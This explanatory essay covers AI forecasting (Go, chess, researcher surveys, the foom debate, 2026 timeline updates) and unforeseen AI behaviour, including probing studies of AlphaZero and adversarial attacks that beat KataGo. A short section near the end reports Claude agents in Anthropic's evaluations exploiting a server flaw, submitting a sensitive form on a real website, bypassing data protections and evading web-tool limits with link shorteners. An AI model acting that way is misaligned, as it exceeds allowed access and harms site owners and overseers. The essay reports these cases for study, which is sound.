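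There were signs before AlphaGo that Go programs could play well without much expert knowledge. IEEE Spectrum's *AIs Have Mastered Chess. Will Go Be Next?* describes a 2009 game on a small 9×9 board in which the program Fuego, given only the rules, played at grandmaster level.

Google's *AlphaGo* (January 2016) reported that experts had expected a program that could beat an elite professional to be at least ten years away. Other forecasts differed, including Yamashita's. Even after AlphaGo had beaten the European champion, Scientific American's *Go Players React to Computer Defeat* reported that experts thought Lee might still win. On the eve of the match, forecasts on the public sites Good Judgment Open and Metaculus put AlphaGo's chances of winning at 65% and 64%.

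### What AI researchers expected

Surveys avoid the problem of choosing which expert to quote. In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 352 machine-learning researchers about when AI would reach various milestones. The typical forecast for writing a good high-school essay was 2026, but ChatGPT could do it in 2022. The typical forecast for matching the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a very hard mathematics exam for undergraduates, was about 34 years, but it took nine. The researchers gave dates for these milestones rather than methods, so their answers don't show whether they thought expert knowledge would be necessary.

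The researchers' forecasts for general AI have also moved earlier. In 2022 the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2060 that machines would outperform people at every task. In the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, that date was 2047, but the date for machines being able to do every human occupation was 2116. The 69-year gap between the answers to two such similar questions suggests that many of the researchers didn't have a settled view.

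### Yudkowsky and Hanson

Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the economist Robin Hanson have disagreed since 2008 about whether a single AI system could improve quickly enough to overtake the rest of the world, a scenario they called "foom". *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their arguments.

In *How Different AGI Software*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias after AlphaGo's success, Robin Hanson argues that most of the value of innovation comes from many small improvements. One clever idea can transform a single product, but a nation grows more steadily because it combines the work of many teams. If an economy depends equally on 100 tasks, an invention that doubles performance on one of them raises the average by only 1%. A system able to do nearly all of the economy's mental work would resemble a nation more than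 a product, so Hanson expects many firms to build it together, with none far ahead. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* adds his view that the human mind came from several modest changes to the brain.

This argument's weak point is its assumption that each invention helps with only a few tasks. If one method improves 80 of the 100 tasks at once, the average jumps too. Yudkowsky thinks such methods exist, and that humans' advantage over chimpanzees came largely from a better general design. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), he counts AlphaGo Zero as evidence for this. People had built up knowledge of Go over centuries, and the program played better without using any of it. One laboratory did this with a simple design, and in about two years Go programs went from never having come close to beating a professional to playing far beyond human level. This happened without self-improving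 AI, which Yudkowsky had expected to be the main cause of fast gains.

Hanson replied that computer science already had many simple, general tools that outperform people, such as methods for sorting lists or fitting a line to data, and that AlphaGo Zero added one more. He said most real problems still require complicated combinations of tools. He thought the best evidence would come from examining the complexity of broadly capable systems. He had earlier asked for a dataset of software innovations that would show whether those in AI are unusually large and general.

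In the 2019 report "Reframing Superintelligence", Eric Drexler, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, expected AI to develop as a growing collection of services, each with a limited task, including some that help build other services. The strongest argument for this is that customers want particular jobs done, and a system built for one job is easier to test and control. AI research could also speed up greatly if companies automated it piece by piece, without any single system rewriting itself. Drexler's forecast therefore allows for fast progress, which Hanson's makes less likely, but not for the single dominant system that Yudkowsky feared.

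### How the three views have done

Yudkowsky's position in 2017 implied that later systems would have simple designs, discard human knowledge and improve suddenly across many tasks. Hanson's view implied complicated systems made of many parts, with knowledge and gains spread over many firms. Drexler's view implied separate systems for translation, programming and mathematics.

Yudkowsky was most accurate about design. In a later comment on his post, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo pointed out that OpenAI's language models GPT-2 and GPT-3 fit the same pattern. Their simple, standard design, with a lot of computation, beat many specialised programs even without extra training for each task. One model can now translate, write software and solve mathematics problems, so models are much less specialised than Drexler expected.

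But language models, unlike AlphaGo Zero, learned from an enormous amount of human writing. Hanson was right that accumulated knowledge would matter, but he didn't expect one general method to absorb so much of it at once. Much of the later training is also specific to certain tasks. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), Charlie O'Neill, who runs model training at Baseten, describes the current recipe as transformers and reinforcement learning in a growing number of practice environments. Somebody has to build each environment and decide what counts as success in it.

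The steepest recent rise was in mathematics. When Epoch AI launched Tier 4 of its FrontierMath benchmark in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its research-level problems. The technology news outlet QbitAI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version in September 2026, 14 months later. A straight line through the early scores would have been a poor forecast. Such a fast gain by a general-purpose model is hard to reconcile with slow progress through many small improvements, although it covers only one kind of task and problems whose answers people already knew.

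The evidence on concentration is mixed. Leela's volunteers soon adopted AlphaZero's method, but the largest language models cost far more to train. In *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert counts two or perhaps three laboratories with access to the best models. By that count, the field is more concentrated than Hanson's picture implies, but no single laboratory is far ahead of all the others.

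Hanson and Yudkowsky both underestimated the progress of deep learning. In his 2017 reply, Hanson mentioned his estimate that human-level AI might take centuries at past rates of progress, which now looks far too long. Yudkowsky has since written that deep learning improved and generalised much faster and earlier than he had argued to Hanson. His central prediction, that an AI would improve itself and rapidly overtake the world, has not come true so far. Drexler's picture fits events better on this point, because AI companies are automating their own research one kind of work at a time.

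### Forecasts made in 2026

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). The group's forecasts had 2027 as the single most likely year for artificial general intelligence, but their medians were later. Many readers nevertheless took the title as a firm date. A forecaster who gives 2027 a 20% chance and every other year less still sees an 80% chance that artificial general intelligence arrives in some other year.

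The group's forecast dates have moved earlier during 2026. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for an AI that could replace a company's human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their original method had "huge weaknesses". It relied on the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, but nobody knows what length would be enough to replace programmers, or whether any length would be enough.

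Lifland, Halstead and colleagues changed their forecasts much more on 10 November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. That is roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers, even if they were the best in the world, than its AI ones. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

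Their main evidence is an estimate by METR that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. On a logarithmic scale, 80% of a doubling is

2^0.8 = 1.74

which matches the group's figure of 1.7 times the old pace. But METR would not be surprised if the overall speed-up were anywhere from 1.3 to 3. The same calculation then gives AI's contribution as anywhere from 1.2 to 2.4. The low end is the level that one version of the group's forecast assumes for May 2026, so it would mean little or no acceleration since then.

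The group combined this estimate with several other methods.

| Method | Predicted date of a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend recent gains in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend reports by staff of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Use the group's full model, assuming a speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |

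The methods mostly agree, but they aren't independent, since they all rely on recent figures from a few companies. The group's own model had also given less than a 4% chance of such a large speed-up by November, even with Kokotajlo's settings, which were the most aggressive. The model may have been wrong, as Lifland and colleagues mostly think, or METR's estimate may be too high.

Lambert made the opposite case in March. He accepts that AI is making research much easier and expected at least a year of rapid progress. But he argues that AI can improve itself explosively only if models can improve models, each improvement makes the next one bigger, and the process doesn't lose efficiency along the way. He expects efficiency losses to grow as companies add computers and agents, because much of the extra work repeats what others have done. Agents can already lower a single measure such as a model's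 test loss, but a good researcher has to improve many things at once without damaging others. He thinks over 90% of the difficulty in the last stage of training is in the final 1–3% of performance.

He concludes that progress will look more like a straight line than an exponential curve. This doesn't rule out the AI Futures Project's date, because the project's straight-line method also predicts a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. The two sides disagree more about what would happen after that, and about whether the measured gains in research ability are the ones that matter.

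John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, gave a related reason for slower progress when Patel asked what might prevent an AI takeoff by 2036. A model may write far more code than a person, but the work still waits for whatever the model does badly. Suppose AI makes 80% of a research project 100 times faster and leaves the other 20% unchanged. The whole project then goes only

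1/(0.2 + 0.8/100) = 4.8

times faster. The answer depends heavily on that 20%. If AI learns to do half of it at the same speed, the project goes about 9 times faster.

### Judging the forecasters

The chess and Go forecasts that came closest relied on computer speed or measured trends rather than on how soon programs would acquire human knowledge. This pattern is useful but rests on two games and a few forecasters, and two events determined how accurate nearly all the forecasts were. Levy says his forecast failed partly because he hadn't foreseen that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's founder, would work on Go. If DeepMind had started five years later, Hsu and Yamashita might have been wrong and Levy less wrong.

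Some forecasts are too vague to score as right or wrong. Simon and Newell also predicted that by 1967 a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem. In 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, an open problem in algebra, but people can reasonably disagree about whether that theorem was important enough. They can also disagree about how to judge a forecaster's success. In a 1998 email exchange (Rapaport and Simon 1998), Simon called his predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and wrote that he would make them again for the same reasons.

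People also tend to remember their successful forecasts better than their failed ones. Levy's account in HuffPost includes his correct forecast of 1997 but leaves out his 1973 remark that an electronic world champion belonged in science fiction and his 1996 claim that Kasparov could beat Deep Blue 6–0 if he wanted to. Kasparov did win that match, but only 4–2, after losing the first game. Yudkowsky later recalled that expert forecasters had given AlphaGo a 20% chance against Lee. That is well below the public forecasts at the time, though he may have had a different source in mind.

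In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable trends had moved at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario, a figure they raised to about 75% in July. The result depended on how they averaged. In the original data, averaging over categories of prediction gave 58–66%, but counting each prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

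## Behaviour that designers did not foresee

The forecasts of 2026 are mostly about how capable AI systems will be on average. Someone who knew a chess program's average strength exactly could still mispredict the order in which it would learn skills or the move it would play in a particular position.

### The order in which skills appear

AlphaGo Zero's rating rose smoothly during training, but it learned Go in an order that no human teacher would choose, picking up ladders much later than people do. Silver and colleagues published games from several stages of its three-day run. After 3 hours, the program chased captures like a human beginner. By 19 hours it was playing for territory and keeping its groups alive, and by 70 hours its games were balanced, with several fights at once.

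Ladders in Go are easy for people to follow because the same forced moves repeat along a diagonal. AlphaGo Zero's network had to connect distant stones through layers that each combine only neighbouring points, which may be why it took so long to learn ladders.

In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) traced the order in which the network learned human chess concepts. They took many of these concepts from the hand-written evaluation of Stockfish 8, which has separate terms for material, mobility, king safety and threats. They wrote 116 more themselves, including forks and pins.

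To look for a concept, they trained a probe, a weighted sum of the values in one layer of the network:

estimate of the concept = w₁ × z₁ + w₂ × z₂ + … + b

The z's are the layer's 16,384 values. Training sets the weights w and the constant b using up to 100,000 positions from human games, while AlphaZero's own parameters stay fixed. A penalty keeps most of the weights at zero. If the sum then predicts Stockfish's king-safety score in new positions, the layer contains information about king safety in an easily readable form.

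A perfect probe scores 1, and a probe that always guesses the average scores 0. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021), a longer preprint of the same work, reports scores above 0.75 for Stockfish's total evaluation in the later layers of a well-trained network. For many concepts, probes did poorly on the raw board or on an untrained network, so training must have made the information easier for a probe to read.

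The researchers also measured how well the concepts predicted AlphaZero's own evaluation at each stage of a run of a million training steps.

| Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|
| 2,000 | Material and space began to predict the evaluation |
| 10,000–30,000 | The network learned most of the importance of material |
| 25,000–60,000 | It adopted standard openings |
| From 32,000 | King safety, threats and mobility became much more important |
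| From 128,000 | Its values for the pieces approached the usual human ones |

Some of these changes were abrupt. AlphaZero adopted 1.e4 as a sensible first move within about 10,000 steps, or 1% of its training. The combined probability of its four main replies to 1.e4 started at 20%, as it would for any four of the 20 legal moves, and quickly rose to 80%.

Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the study's authors, compared games between versions from different stages of training before he saw the other results. The version from step 32,000 won all 100 of its games against the one from step 16,000. He attributed the difference to a better grasp of material, which agrees with the probe results.

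Kramnik also thought that AlphaZero learned tactics, such as short forcing combinations, before it learned positional play. The preprint reports a test of this using 1,000 games each from tactical and quiet openings. Between training steps 32,000 and 64,000, AlphaZero gained 365 Elo points in tactical openings and 343 in quiet ones. Over the next 64,000 steps, it gained 152 and 123. This is weak support for Kramnik's view, because quiet openings lead to more draws, which shrink the measured Elo gains. Also, if he was right, gains in quiet openings should have started to catch up in the later period.

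Like people, AlphaZero learned the value of the pieces early, so the order in which it learned was partly similar to ours. Its choice of openings developed differently. Nearly all recorded human games from before 1800 began with 1.e4, and players gradually tried more first moves. AlphaZero started with all 20 possible first moves equally likely and narrowed them down.

The same program can learn to play differently when it is trained again. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times from different random starting parameters. The table shows how likely each trained network was to choose Black's two main replies in the Ruy Lopez, one of the oldest chess openings.

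| Training run | Knight to f6 | Pawn to a6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5% | 89.2% |
| 2 | 92.8% | 2.0% |
| 3 | 88.9% | 4.6% |
| 4 | 7.7% | 85.8% |

Strong players consider the two replies about equally good. AlphaZero's designers could have predicted that each run would find a good reply, but not which one.

### What probes miss

A probe can show that a network contains information about a concept, but not that the network uses it. The probe may also have detected something that only correlates with the concept. McGrath and colleagues couldn't find some concepts, especially ones about pawns, possibly because the penalty on the probe's weights made widely spread information hard to detect. Most of the patterns they found in the later layers remain unexplained.

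The researchers looked at the positions where the probe for Stockfish's total score was furthest off. In all 12 where the probe's estimate was too favourable to White, White could capture Black's queen, often halfway through an exchange of queens. Stockfish's evaluation can ignore such captures because its search always plays the exchange out. AlphaZero's search may stop in the middle, so its network has to account for the rest of the exchange. The hand-written division between search and evaluation therefore affected what the network needed to learn.

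### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

A list of human concepts can't reveal ideas that people don't have yet. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for such ideas by comparing the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with lines it rejected. For each comparison they looked for a set of weights v, with as many zeros as possible, such that

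v · z(preferred line) ≥ v · z(rejected line)

at every step, where z again stands for the network's internal values. Whatever v measures, the preferred plan has at least as much of it. They also reversed the inequality to find things that a plan avoids.

The researchers found many candidate concepts in AlphaZero, but most were useless. They kept a concept only if examples of it helped an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero find the right moves in new positions, which ruled out 97.6% of the candidates. They dropped 27.1% of the rest because those concepts did not seem specific to AlphaZero's games.

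Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried puzzles based on the concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Altogether they went from 25% to 47%. By concept, their scores rose for eight, stayed the same for three and fell for two.

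In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural square. AlphaZero first attacked with the bishop from g5, which provoked Black into pushing a pawn, and then retreated to e3. The pawn move weakened Black's king just enough for White to give up a queen for a knight and a bishop a few moves later.

The gains are encouraging, but four people are a small sample, and "solved" means that they chose AlphaZero's move. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the players may simply have learned to look for stranger moves. They checked for a general effect of this kind in the weaker version of AlphaZero by also training it on random positions, which helped it much less, but they ran no such comparison for the grandmasters. The researchers also found it hard to put the concepts into words, so the players may have learned something useful that nobody can yet write down as a rule.

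### Look-ahead inside the network

Leela's network looks ahead in some positions, although nobody programmed it to. In one test, Jenner and colleagues made a small change to a puzzle that altered the network's preferred move. They then copied the network's internal values for a single square from the changed puzzle into the original. This had little effect for most squares, but for the square the player would move to on the turn after the current one, it reduced the chance of the right move by the equivalent of a drop from 50% to 13%.

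They also found a single link that carries information from that future square back to the square of the current move. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, removing it had an effect comparable to a drop from 50% to 18% or lower. Removing the other 4,095 links in the same part of the network did much less.

The researchers had selected about 22,500 puzzles from 900,000, keeping only those that Leela's network solved and a weaker network didn't. The results therefore show that the network can look ahead, but not how often it does.

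Knowing that a network looks ahead also isn't enough to predict its move. Sandmann and colleagues studied the puzzles in which Leela's network finds the right move partway through its calculation and then drops it for a safer one, so a prediction based on the look-ahead would have been wrong every time. In 97.0% of them, the network's own evaluation was higher after the right move than after the move it chose. In 63.4%, the right move remained its first choice until the final step of the last layer.

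### A blind spot in Go

By 2022 the Go program KataGo was far stronger than any human player. Wang and colleagues trained another program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022). The attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although amateurs could easily beat the attacker. If the attacker's general play was 2,000 Elo points weaker than KataGo's, the Elo formula would have predicted that it would win about one game in 100,000.

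In the most effective attack, the attacker places a group of stones and lets KataGo surround it, so that KataGo's stones form a closed loop. The attacker then slowly surrounds the loop. KataGo treats the loop as safe until it's too late to save it, and loses all of it at once. This may be because the network judges a group by passing information about its liberties from stone to stone, and counts some liberties twice when the stones form a loop.

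More search didn't remove the weakness. The attacker could still beat KataGo when KataGo ran 10 million simulations per move, probably because the search relied on the same mistaken evaluation until the capture was very close. One of the researchers, a Go player, learned the attack and beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

A perfect Go strategy would not have this weakness. Self-play had brought KataGo closer to perfect play only in the positions that came up in games against copies of itself, and those games probably contained few of these rings.

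KataGo's developers responded by adding positions from the attack to its training data. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports what happened when researchers retrained the attacker against the improved networks.

| KataGo network | Simulations per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |

Between the two tests, KataGo's developer had added positions from newer attacks, including the one that won 65%. The next attacker made larger, more oblong rings. Newly trained attackers also beat a system trained through repeated rounds of attack and defence, and a network with a different design. The win rates were lower than the original 97%, so the repairs may have made attacks harder to find.

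Going by these results, the problem was still unsolved in 2026. KataGo has trained further since May 2024, so the 56% may not apply to its current network. Finding out would require training a new attacker against that network. Testing it with old attacks wouldn't be enough, because each repair worked against the attacks it had trained on.

### Gaps in hand-written programs

Hand-written programs had exploitable gaps too. In 2008 the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura beat Rybka, then the leading chess program, in a fast online game by giving up material and locking the pawns so that neither side could make progress. Rybka's evaluation put it well ahead, so it opened up its own position to avoid a draw. Anyone who knew that a program counted material and avoided draws when ahead could have predicted this mistake without playing a game.

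Deep Blue surprised its builders near the end of its first game against Kasparov in 1997 by making a rook move that nobody could explain. The statistician Nate Silver reports in *The Signal and the Noise* (2012) that a bug had made the program pick a legal move at random. The engineers had seen the bug before and thought they had fixed it, but they had missed a case. They found and corrected the faulty code the next day.

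Readable code didn't guarantee predictable play, and some code, such as Rybka's, was secret. Deep Blue's thousands of evaluation terms interacted with its search in ways that nobody could work out by reading them one at a time. Its builders found many recurring mistakes by watching games, but they could usually trace a mistake to a rule and check that a change had removed the cause. KataGo's developers could only add training examples and see whether the next attack still worked.

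### What people watch and what they say they want

A recommender can surprise its designers even when it does exactly what its objective rewards. Clicks and watch time record what people do, sometimes on impulse, which can differ from what they say in surveys when they stop to think.

In 2017 Facebook began counting an emoji reaction as worth five likes, according to the Washington Post's *Five points for anger, one for a "like"* (2021). Its data scientists later found that posts with many angry reactions were especially likely to contain misinformation and toxic content. In 2020 the company cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero, and people used Facebook as much as before. Engineers could read and change the original weight, but they failed to predict how people would respond to it and could not have learned this from reading the code.

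*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared Twitter's algorithmic feed with a chronological one for about 800 users. Of the political tweets in the algorithmic feed, 62% expressed anger and 46% were hostile to the other side, compared with 52% and 38% in the chronological feed. Users slightly preferred the algorithm's tweets overall, but not its political ones. Ranking tweets by what users said they wanted reduced the hostility, though it might also have shown people more tweets from their own side.

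Telling a recommender what you don't want may not help much. In *Does This Button Work?* (2022), Mozilla tested YouTube's controls with data from more than 20,000 volunteers, who may not be typical viewers. The button for blocking a channel prevented 43% of unwanted recommendations, and the dislike button prevented only 12%.

It is harder to show that feeds change what people believe. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues gave randomly chosen Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 US election. These users spent less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content, but their political attitudes and knowledge did not change measurably. Bagchi and colleagues objected in 2024 that Meta had introduced emergency measures against misinformation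 during the experiment, which may have made the usual algorithm look better than it otherwise would have.

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned about 5,000 US users of X to a chronological or algorithmic feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching the algorithm on moved some political opinions in a conservative direction, but switching it off did not move them back. One reason is that the algorithm had led people to follow new accounts, which they kept following after it was switched off. This could also explain why Facebook's experiment, which only switched the algorithm off, found so little effect.

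Two careful studies of YouTube-style recommendations found small effects or the opposite of what critics feared. Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2024) used automated accounts that first copied real people's viewing histories. Some accounts then kept copying the person's choices, while others followed only YouTube's recommendations. Those that followed the recommendations watched less partisan videos on average. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) showed nearly 9,000 people different sets of recommendations on a site that resembled YouTube, and found little effect on their political views. That experiment tested short exposure, so it can't rule out changes that build up over years.

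The results differ partly because the studies measure different things. A feed can show people much more hostile content without changing their opinions enough to detect in a few weeks. The platforms and their algorithms also differ, and a result from one year may not hold after a company changes its algorithm's weights.

### Agents that work around restrictions

Language-model agents can also pursue tasks in ways their designers didn't intend. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases where Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around a token or fee that protected data, and used link-shortening services to evade the limits of its web tool. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. The company reports minimal real-world impact, but it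 cut off live web access in all its internal tests (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*).

### What inspection and testing can recover

Anyone who reads Shannon's basic formula can see that it has no term for the centre of the board, but nobody can yet tell from reading KataGo's parameters that it misjudges ring-shaped groups. Wang and colleagues examined the network's internal values for such groups only after the attacks had exposed the weakness.

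Inspection is better at explaining a known failure than at finding an unknown one. It can sometimes also suggest a repair. For example, Sandmann and colleagues steered Leela's network away from safe moves, though they tested this on puzzles where the safe move was wrong.

Testing can put a limit on how often a system fails. If it passes n independent tests without a failure, then with 95% confidence its failure rate is below about

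3/n

If a Go program never misjudges a ring of stones in 1,000 ordinary games, it probably makes that mistake in fewer than 0.3% of such games. But that limit applies only to games like the ones in the test. An attacker chooses which positions to create, and can use a mistake that almost never comes up in ordinary play to win most games. Training another program to look for failures tests the worst case much better, although it can show only that a weakness exists, not that none remain.

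Exact rules can restore some of the lost predictability. For example, a search can catch a checkmate that the network misses, and a short hand-written routine could count the liberties of a ring of stones in Go, now that people know about this weakness. Recommenders have no such rules, so their designers have to keep surveying viewers and repeating live experiments, and the results may change whenever the system changes.
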